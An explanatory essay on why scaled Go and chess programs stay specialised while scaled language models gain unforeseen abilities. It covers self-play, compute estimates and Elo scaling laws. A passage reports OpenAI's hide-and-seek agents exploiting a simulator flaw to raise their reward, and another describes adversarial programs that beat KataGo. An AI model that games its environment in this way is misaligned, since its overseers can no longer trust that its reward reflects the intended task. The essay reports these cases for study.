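# Why scaled game-playing AI stays specialised while scaled language models gain unforeseen abilities

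## Two kinds of system and what scaling means

In machine learning, scaling means training a system with more computation, usually together with a larger network and more data. Since about 2015, AI companies have scaled two kinds of system. Narrow systems perform one task or a small fixed set of tasks. The best known are the Go programs of DeepMind, an AI company in London. General models train on broad data and can attempt tasks that nobody specified during training. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, which train on text. With more computation, the Go programs became stronger than any human at Go but still couldn't do anything else, while language models gained some skill at translation, arithmetic, programming and many other tasks, including some that could do harm. Developers know beforehand what scaling will improve in a Go program, but they can only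 partly predict what it will improve in a language model and have to find out the rest by testing.

### Networks, loss and reward

Both kinds of system are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In AlphaZero, a DeepMind game program from 2017, the input is the position on the board, and the output is a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates how the game will end. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

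The parameters start out random, so an untrained network produces senseless moves or text. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise at the true next token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's loss, one part of which is the squared difference between the predicted result and the real one, with a win worth +1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1. If the network predicted +0.6 for a position and the game ended in defeat, this part of the loss is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm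 calculates which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes.

Programmers therefore write the learning procedure, and training determines how the network solves the task. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes that the specific abilities of a new language model are "discovered, not designed". Strictly speaking, this is also true of game programs. Nobody programmed chess openings into AlphaZero, but it discovered the twelve most popular among humans by playing against itself. Unlike a language model, though, AlphaZero could only make discoveries about chess.

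Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In Go, the reward comes only at the end of the game. A policy is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions, such as the probabilities AlphaZero assigns to moves. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, uses no such reward, because the right answer at each step is the next token in the text. A language model can still serve as a policy whose actions are tokens, and developers treat it as one when they apply RL.

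A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, used to test a system after training. It might be a hundred games against a known opponent for a chess program, or a list of sums or exam questions for a language model. In Go, training and testing have the same goal, since the program trains to win and its developers check whether it wins. Language models are trained to predict the next token, but almost everyone wants them for other tasks, such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. People learn how well a model does these tasks only by trying them.

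### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a database of games by human players and then improved it through play against itself. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games (Plaat, 2020), the win was unexpected because Go programs had been at strong amateur level for years and experts in computer games had thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away. The result of this training was a program that could choose Go moves and estimate who was ahead.

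AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, trained without human games. It started with the rules and random play, and generated its own training data by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that the longest run took about 29 million games over about 40 days and produced a stronger Go player.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017, using a version of the same method that also worked for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, the reigning champion shogi program. It also won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the algorithm was general across board games but each network played only one. Accounts of AlphaZero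 as a single program that mastered three games are therefore slightly misleading.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Its only training task was to predict the next token in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt in fluent paragraphs and make crude attempts at summarising, translating and answering questions, none of which had been a training task.

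GPT-3, in May 2020, kept the same method but enlarged nearly everything else. It had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. A user could describe a task in the prompt and add a few worked examples, and GPT-3 would attempt a new one. It could translate between languages, answer trivia questions, add three-digit numbers, and write essays and simple code. It did few of these things well, and systems built for a particular task still beat it on most of the dozens of benchmarks that OpenAI tried. But GPT-3 used the same parameters for every task, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of them.

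### What the computation bought

The computation used to train these systems can be compared in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Estimation*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token for training a language model. Running the network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros).

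Published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, put it at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. With the same analysis's figure for AlexNet, that makes roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. A forum post by alexlyzhov (2021), *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, used about 2 × 10²³. On that estimate, GPT-3 took only about one and a half times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a comparison that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) also put AlphaGo Zero above 10²³, but a later Epoch AI table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, which would put GPT-3 nearly 480 times higher.

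The estimates probably differ more than two hundredfold because they count different things. The gap is too large for ordinary imprecision to explain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, gives error margins of 3, 10 or 31 times, depending on how good the evidence is. A self-play system has to generate its own training data, which takes most of the computation. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks on them. At 800 runs of the network per move and about 200 moves per game, one game requires about 160,000 runs before any training. The high estimates include these runs, while the low one seems to count only the parameter updates. The definition that Our World in Data reproduces does list "backpropagation gradient updates" as one basis for the calculation.

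For a comparison of what each budget bought, the games belong in the bill, since without them there would have been no player. AlphaGo Zero then comes out at about half to two thirds of GPT-3. A reader who prefers the low figure can set the Go programs aside and look at two later game-playing systems in Epoch AI's table:

| System | Year | Training compute, FLOP | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
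| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ (earlier estimates: 1.5 to 2 × 10²³) | play Go |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | write fluent text; attempt many language tasks, badly |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | play the video game StarCraft II |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | play the video game Dota 2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | attempt most tasks that can be put in text, with middling results |

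AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, used about a third of GPT-3's compute and played one video game. GPT-2 used less than a fiftieth of AlphaStar's compute, yet it attempted tasks it had not been trained for. The contrast therefore does not depend on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's compute. Sevilla and colleagues collect cost estimates, which they call rough, of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so larger budgets for language models do not explain the contrast either.

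These figures record how much computation companies used at the time, and the amount needed for a given skill falls. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go player from scratch to a level comparable with AlphaGo's on seven graphics processors in five months. Superhuman Go never inherently required 10²³ operations. The puzzle is why the builders of game systems got deep skill in one game from computation on that scale, while OpenAI got shallow competence at nearly everything.

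### Wide, sudden and unforeseen

Discussions of language models often conflate three claims: that the models have a wide range of abilities, that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and that nobody foresaw them. CSET notes that the common use of "emergent" for language models combines suddenness and unpredictability (a later section covers the formal definition). The three claims are separate, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

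A system can have a wide range of abilities without any surprises. For example, a company could train one network on a list of a hundred tasks and watch its scores rise gradually on all of them, as planned. AlphaZero's skill at shogi, by contrast, appeared suddenly. It went from random moves to outplaying Elmo in less than two hours of training, so its results against that opponent would have gone from hopeless to winning over a short stretch of extra computation. But the skill was extremely narrow, and producing it was the purpose of the project.

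An ability can also be unforeseen without appearing suddenly. It may improve gradually from one model to the next and surprise people only when somebody first measures it. CSET points out that nobody can predict capabilities they never thought to measure. An ability may also go unused in a finished model. Researchers found that asking a language model to "think step by step" could make it much better at mathematics with no further training, so earlier tests had understated what those models could do.

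An ability can be unforeseen because it arrives earlier than expected or because nobody expected it at all. AlphaGo's victory came years before experts expected it, but DeepMind had been working towards winning at Go. With a language model, the surprise can be an ability that nobody had aimed for or planned to test. This second kind of surprise is worse for safety, because testers who expect a skill at least have a test ready, even if they are wrong about when it will appear.

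### Narrow does not mean reinforcement learning

The game programs used reinforcement learning (RL) and GPT-3's pre-training did not, but RL does not by itself make a system narrow, meaning able to do only a small range of tasks. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images, with no reward and no self-play, and could only sort images into categories. The original AlphaGo first trained by predicting the next move in human games, much as a language model predicts the next token in human text. A network with that training alone would still have played only Go. Developers also now routinely apply RL to language models after pre-training, and the models still answer questions on every subject. The other candidate explanations for AlphaGo Zero's confinement to Go are the content of its self-play and what its inputs and outputs could represent.

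## How self-play turns compute into playing strength

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by repeating one cycle. The network guided a search through possible continuations, the search chose the moves in games the program played against itself, and the network trained on those games. The improved network then guided the search in the next games. Each round uses computation, and in board games small enough for researchers to train hundreds of players, strength usually rises with computation along a regular curve until play is perfect.

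### The training loop

The cycle begins with a board position. The network returns move probabilities, p, and an estimate, v, of the result for the player to move. A program that simply played the most probable move would not look ahead.

Monte Carlo tree search adds the looking ahead. It runs many simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero), each of which starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that new position, and the search adds the value to a running average for every move along the line. At each step, the search gives every candidate move a score and follows the highest. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula that KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same method, uses for this:

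score = V + 1.1 × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Here V is the average value of the positions the search has reached after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N_total is the number that have tried any move from that position. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions in the search. The second favours moves that the network rates highly or that few simulations have tried.

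Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 70 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 10 times, with an average value of 0.30. A's score is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, and B's is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. If C scores less than B, the search tries B next, even though the network gave B the lowest probability. If B keeps returning good values, most of the remaining simulations will go to it.

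Each move's share of the simulations becomes its new probability, and the full set of these probabilities is written π. If B finishes with 500 of the 800 simulations, A with 200 and C with 100, π gives B a probability of 0.625. The program picks its move according to π, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z (+1, 0 or −1). To avoid always exploring the same moves, the program mixes random noise into p at the start of each search.

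Training uses the positions from these games, each with its π and its z. Silver and colleagues give AlphaZero's full loss as

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. For the second, the program multiplies each move's probability in π by the logarithm of its probability in p, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, equal the search's probabilities, π, which in the example would lower it from 1.72 to 0.90. In the third term, θ stands for all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.00003 in KataGo). This regularising term keeps the parameters small, which makes it harder for the network to fit chance features of particular games.

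AlphaZero made 700,000 such updates, each on 4,096 positions, and used the latest network to generate the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated the games, and a new one replaced it only after winning 55 per cent of the games in a test match. AlphaGo Zero also turned each Go position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero did not do this because chess has no such symmetry (pawns only move forwards).

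### How the network becomes its own teacher

When DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, it wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher". The network can learn from moves it helped to choose because the network and the search together play better than the network alone. A capture three moves away may be hard to recognise in the current position, but it is obvious once the stones are off the board, and the search uses that later position to help choose the current move. Training moves p towards π, so the network learns to produce in one run part of what previously took hundreds of runs. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can improve on them again.

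The network's estimates guide the play, but the rules of the game determine who has won. If the network overrates a type of position, the program will steer towards it, lose, and receive a training example that lowers the estimate. AlphaZero therefore needed no human judgement of whether a move was good.

How much the network can learn from the search depends on how much computation the search gets. Wu reports that with too few simulations, the search's move probabilities, π, usually stay close to the network's own, p, so the network's choice of moves hardly improves. But longer searches leave time for fewer games, and the network needs many games to learn to predict results. KataGo therefore ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest. In a test without this mix of searches, training took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

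A self-play program generates its own training data, so the data never run out. Human game records are finite, and a network that imitates them has no examples of play beyond the human level. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay close enough for the results to be informative. KataGo generated 4.2 million games and 241 million training positions in 19 days, and could have generated more with more computing time.

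The supply of games is unlimited, but as Wu points out, each game yields only one noisy result for training the value estimate v. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. Wu therefore had the network also predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board at the end, so that an error in one corner produced a correction for that corner. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

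### Hex: a straight line from random to perfect play

To relate strength to computation, researchers need a way to measure strength. Most use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings r_i and r_j, the first player's expected score per game is

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a defeat 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only differences matter, so researchers can choose any player as the zero point.

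Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits the study because its difficulty changes with board size while its rules stay the same. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions of the models from different stages of training and had each pair play 1,024 games. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as the zero point for their ratings.

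Jones plotted the best rating any model had reached at each amount of training compute, and the curve had the same shape on every board size. It was flat while models played more or less at random, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase, and flattened again at perfect play.

Larger boards shifted the curve regularly, with each extra row multiplying the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed for any improvement over random play by four. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 adds six rows, so perfect play on the largest board took about 7⁶, or 118,000, times as much compute as on the smallest. But a single graphics card could still train a perfect 9×9 player in under three hours. Curves fitted only to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the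 fit.

Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, which might mean a model had found a key insight. He saw no such jumps as either compute or board size grew, but he cautioned that Hex's simple rules might be the reason.

A player can also use computation during a game, by searching more positions before each move. Jones varied this test-time compute on the 9×9 board and found that each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about 15 times less search at the same strength, down to a search of a single position. He had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. AlphaZero's match against the chess program Stockfish fits this pattern. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second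 and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero's trained network directed its search to more promising moves.

### From Elo to a power law

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero players on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and each turn ends with the rotation of a quarter of the board. Players have at most seven possible moves per turn in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros varied network size and the amount of training, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 players for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

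Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Neumann and Gros point out that this relationship implies a power law, in which strength is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent.

1. Give each player a strength γ, such that i's expected score against j is E_i = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). A player with three times its opponent's strength then scores 3/4.
2. Define the Elo rating as r = 400 log₁₀ γ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in step 1 by γ_i gives E_i = 1 / (1 + γ_j/γ_i). Since γ_j/γ_i equals 10^((r_j − r_i)/400), this is the Elo formula.
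3. Suppose that Elo is a straight line in the logarithm of compute C, so that r = k log₁₀ C + b. Setting this equal to 400 log₁₀ γ and solving for γ shows that γ is a constant times C^α, where α = k/400.
4. Put this strength into the formula for the expected score. The constant cancels, which leaves E_i = 1 / (1 + (C_j/C_i)^α).

The exponent α for compute was 0.55 in both games. If player i has ten times the compute of player j, i's expected score is 1/(1 + (1/10)^0.55), or about 0.78, which is a lead of 220 Elo points. A hundred times the compute gives an expected score of 0.93, and a thousand times gives 0.98.

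Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a player's strength, γ, to a number of lottery tickets, with one random draw deciding the game. With α = 0.55, ten times the compute gives a player about 3.5 times as many tickets. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the tickets by the same factor, but the player's expected score against a fixed opponent has less and less room to rise.

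Jones had noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time, as if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. That would mean an exponent of exactly 1, but Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's slope, which gives a player with twice the compute an expected score of about 0.71. They do not know why the exponent for Hex is more than twice that for their own games. The games differ, and Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. The straight line appears in all three games, but its slope in one setting does not reliably predict its slope in another.

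When Neumann and Gros trained every network long enough that compute was no longer the limit, playing strength also followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Combined with the power law for compute, this means the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. Training should also end well before the player stops improving, because a larger network would make better use of the remaining compute.

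### The ceiling of perfect play

In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, every position has a best result that the player to move can force, whatever the opponent does. A perfect player always secures that result, and no amount of training can improve on it, so the curves of playing strength against compute have to flatten at perfect play.

A flat curve could also mean that training has stalled. To check, Neumann and Gros compared their players with a Connect Four solver, a program that calculates perfect play, and found that the players on the flat part of the curve were within 10 Elo points of it. For Pentago, they built a near-perfect opponent that took its moves in the first half of the game from a four-terabyte database of solved positions. This check matters because Neumann and Gros (2024) found, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, that larger networks eventually played worse at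 Oware and Checkers for reasons unrelated to the ceiling of perfect play.

Harder games have higher ceilings on playing strength. In Hex, each extra row adds about 500 Elo to the distance between random and perfect play. Many experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale at the top. Go has almost no draws because the second player usually receives 7.5 points in compensation, and the half point prevents ties. Nobody has solved Go on the full 19×19 board, so nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

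Extra playing strength stops being useful much sooner for someone who only wants to beat people. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion. More computation still makes chess programs stronger, but the difference shows only in games against other programs.

### Why a single score makes progress easy to read

A Go program trains for the same thing its developers test, which is winning, so they can track its progress with one number. The rules determine who has won, without dispute or extra work. Better openings, sharper endgames and a more accurate sense of who is ahead all lead to more wins, so they all raise that number.

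Less direct measures of playing strength can mislead even in board games. Neumann and Gros tested their networks on positions that a solver had labelled with the right answers. The loss on these positions was a poor predictor of how strength grew, so they had to measure strength through actual games.

The choice of score also affects how regular progress looks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) rated the same players by average points and by Elo in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings, they compared every pair of players on the same 1,024 levels and counted the player with more points on each level as the winner. These players used RL without tree search or self-play, so the experiment also tests whether the straight line depends on AlphaZero's method.

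Zheng and colleagues fitted lines to training runs of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP and found that Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. They then trained players with 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run in the fit. The forecasts were 1,392 and 2,267 Elo, and the players reached 1,312 and 2,186, about 80 points lower in each game. That is fairly close for players rated more than a thousand points above random play. Average points scored were much harder to forecast, and in Craftax they did not follow a line even within the range of the fit.

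Craftax also shows that an overall score can improve while a skill fades. With about 10¹⁴ FLOP, below the range of the fit, players earned most of their points by fighting enemies. With three times as much compute, they had learned to enter a dungeon, which was worth more, and had largely stopped fighting. Only a separate count of their achievements in the game revealed this change.

A smooth rise in Elo can look sudden when measured against a single opponent. A program has to gain 800 Elo to go from scoring 0.09 against that opponent to scoring 0.91. At Jones's slope in Hex, this takes about 40 times the compute, which is a short stretch of a training run that spans many factors of ten. AlphaZero's rapid rise past the shogi program Elmo may have been a steady improvement of this kind.

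### What is known for Go

Neumann and Gros warn that their laws may not apply to Go. It has a larger board, more possible moves and different ways of winning, and DeepMind used a different type of network for it. If the laws do hold, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for the compute used to train them, and networks up to a hundred times larger could have produced stronger players with the same compute. Neumann and Gros see a possible sign of this in the long final stretch of DeepMind's training runs, when the players hardly improved.

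The broadest evidence on Go itself comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collects 104 observations of Go programs since 1990. On average, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points. This is not a scaling law in the same sense as the others, because the programs used many different algorithms and the study measured hardware speed in operations per second, not total training computation. Computing power explained 49 per cent of the variation in strength, compared with 88 per cent for chess programs, and a typical Go program was about 400 Elo points away from the trend line.

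| Source | Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent α | Expected score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | about 500 | about 1.3 | 0.95 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go, many programs | 246 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

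Four of the five slopes lie between 220 and 246, probably by coincidence, since they describe different kinds of computation and different pools of opponents.

In KataGo's training run on the full board, Wu began with a small network and moved to larger ones. The program played like a strong amateur after 18 hours, like a strong professional after 42 hours, and better than any human after seven and a half days. By day 19 it had gained another 405 Elo. Wu's figures for network size, search length and training positions imply that total self-play computation grew by a factor of 150 to 250 between the first and last of these networks, while the rating rose by 1,352 points. That is roughly 600 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, closer to Jones's figure for Hex than to the average across Go programs. The estimate is rough and comes from one run, in which Wu also changed some training settings.

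The same run shows how much playing strength depends on the method. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu used fewer than 30 graphics processors for 19 days, while Facebook had used 2,000 for about two weeks. A scaling law describes what more compute will do for one method, so a better method may still reach the same strength with far less compute.

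Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which Jones calls its central limitation. The ratings are worthless in rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails. Go comes much closer to meeting it, but a high rating still reflects only the opponents that a program has faced. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a later version of KataGo had at least 15,900 processor-days of training, about 30 times as much as Wu's original run, and it still had flaws that a specially trained opponent could exploit.

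## Why the skill stays inside the game

More self-play could only have made AlphaZero a better player, because its network handles only board games and earns a reward only for winning. Within those limits, game-playing systems have surprised their builders with brilliant moves and blunders that a beginner would avoid. The limits come mostly from the training tasks, because reinforcement learning (RL) has produced much broader agents when researchers trained them on many tasks.

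### Inputs, outputs and reward

AlphaZero's network cannot take in a question or produce words because its inputs and outputs are designed for a specific board game. It receives a position as a stack of grids called planes. For Go, there are 17 planes of 19 × 19 numbers: eight for the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight for the opponent's stones, and one for the player's colour. The network returns 362 move probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Silver and colleagues used 119 planes of 8 × 8 numbers for chess, with 4,672 possible moves, and 362 planes of 9 × 9 numbers for shogi, with 11,259. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

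A network trained on shogi therefore can't take in a Go position. An engineer could get round this by padding the boards to one size or replacing the first and last layers. But the layers in between would still hold knowledge about shogi, such as which squares a piece attacks and when a king is in danger, while Go has no kings and its stones never move. At best, the modified network would have a head start on learning Go through self-play. DeepMind instead reused the learning procedure from game to game. The three networks had the same design, and DeepMind adjusted only the amount of random noise in the search for each game, based on the typical number of legal moves.

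The reward narrows the learning further. AlphaZero's network is trained to predict the game's result and the moves its search chooses, so training doesn't reinforce a change that helps only with something else. Some of what a strong player learns sounds useful elsewhere, such as counting territory or weighing one threat against another, but the network holds this knowledge only as a way of turning stones into move probabilities. The extra predictions that Wu added to KataGo, such as who will own each point at the end of the game, are also about Go.

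### Surprises within the domain

The most famous surprise from a narrow system is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, at a stage when professionals usually play on the third or fourth line. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's team later found that the network, which had first learned from human games, estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. AlphaGo's search selected it anyway, and AlphaGo won the game. Plaat writes that human players now study AlphaGo's unusual moves for inspiration. Still, move 37 was a legal move that helped AlphaGo win at Go, and DeepMind had built the program to find such moves.

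*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes a longer series of surprises. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward while they were all out of sight and a penalty when the seekers could see any of them, and the seekers earned the reverse. Agents got no reward for touching a box. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to shut themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the floor. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well. OpenAI had not known that its environment allowed some of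 these strategies.

The environment determines how strange the surprises can be. The rules of Go are short and DeepMind knew every legal move, so move 37 could surprise people only by how good it was. The rules of a physics simulator have consequences that its programmers haven't worked out, and RL will find the ones that increase reward. In box surfing, the seekers turned a flaw in the simulator into a tactic.

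The hide-and-seek skills did not transfer far. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, such as keeping count of objects and building a shelter. Agents with hide-and-seek training did better than agents without it on three of the five, but the gains were modest.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, but its network came to contain many of the ideas that human players use. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) calculated the values of human concepts, such as material balance and king safety, for a large set of positions. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could recover these values from the numbers inside the network. For many concepts, the formula became much more accurate as training went on. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the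 paper, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and judged that it learned the value of the pieces first and king safety later. Recovering a concept with a formula shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it to choose moves.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that human players do not have. They looked for patterns of activity that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse alternatives. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, though with so few players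 and puzzles, practice or luck could explain part of the gain. If the result holds, AlphaZero had knowledge that its builders did not plan and the best human players lacked, but that knowledge was still limited to chess.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program's skill can fail even within its own game, because self-play covers only the positions it tends to reach against itself. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) studied chess puzzles that most human players can solve but AlphaZero finds hard. They argue that AlphaZero settles on one nearly optimal way of playing, which may not carry over to unfamiliar positions. They trained a single network to act as a team of players and rewarded all but one for arranging their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero, and it gained 50 Elo in ordinary chess when it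 could choose which player to use.

AlphaGo had shown a similar weakness in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, the only one it lost to him. The program had given Lee's move 78 a very low probability. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move, but that its estimate of its chances of winning did not reflect this until around move 87.

An opponent can also steer a program into such positions deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's parameters, and in the games it could only place stones or pass. It learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, so its training did not push it to become good at Go in general.

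The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang's team blocked this trick and trained a second adversary with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

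KataGo lost most of its games to the second adversary even with extensive search. With 4,096 simulations per move, which make it much stronger than any human in normal play, it lost 97 per cent. With ten million, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72 per cent.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, a cycle that Elo ratings cannot represent. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

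Someone who knows the ring attack can give KataGo a head start, but in ordinary play even the best human needs one. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he started with two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and then protected his lead.

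### Attempts to repair the flaw

People can explain the ring attack to a novice, so it should be easy to defend against. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the training games in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others.

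The second defence alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. Each time KataGo learned to beat an adversary, a new adversary learned to beat the updated KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old type might judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings, but the ring attack also beat the transformer.

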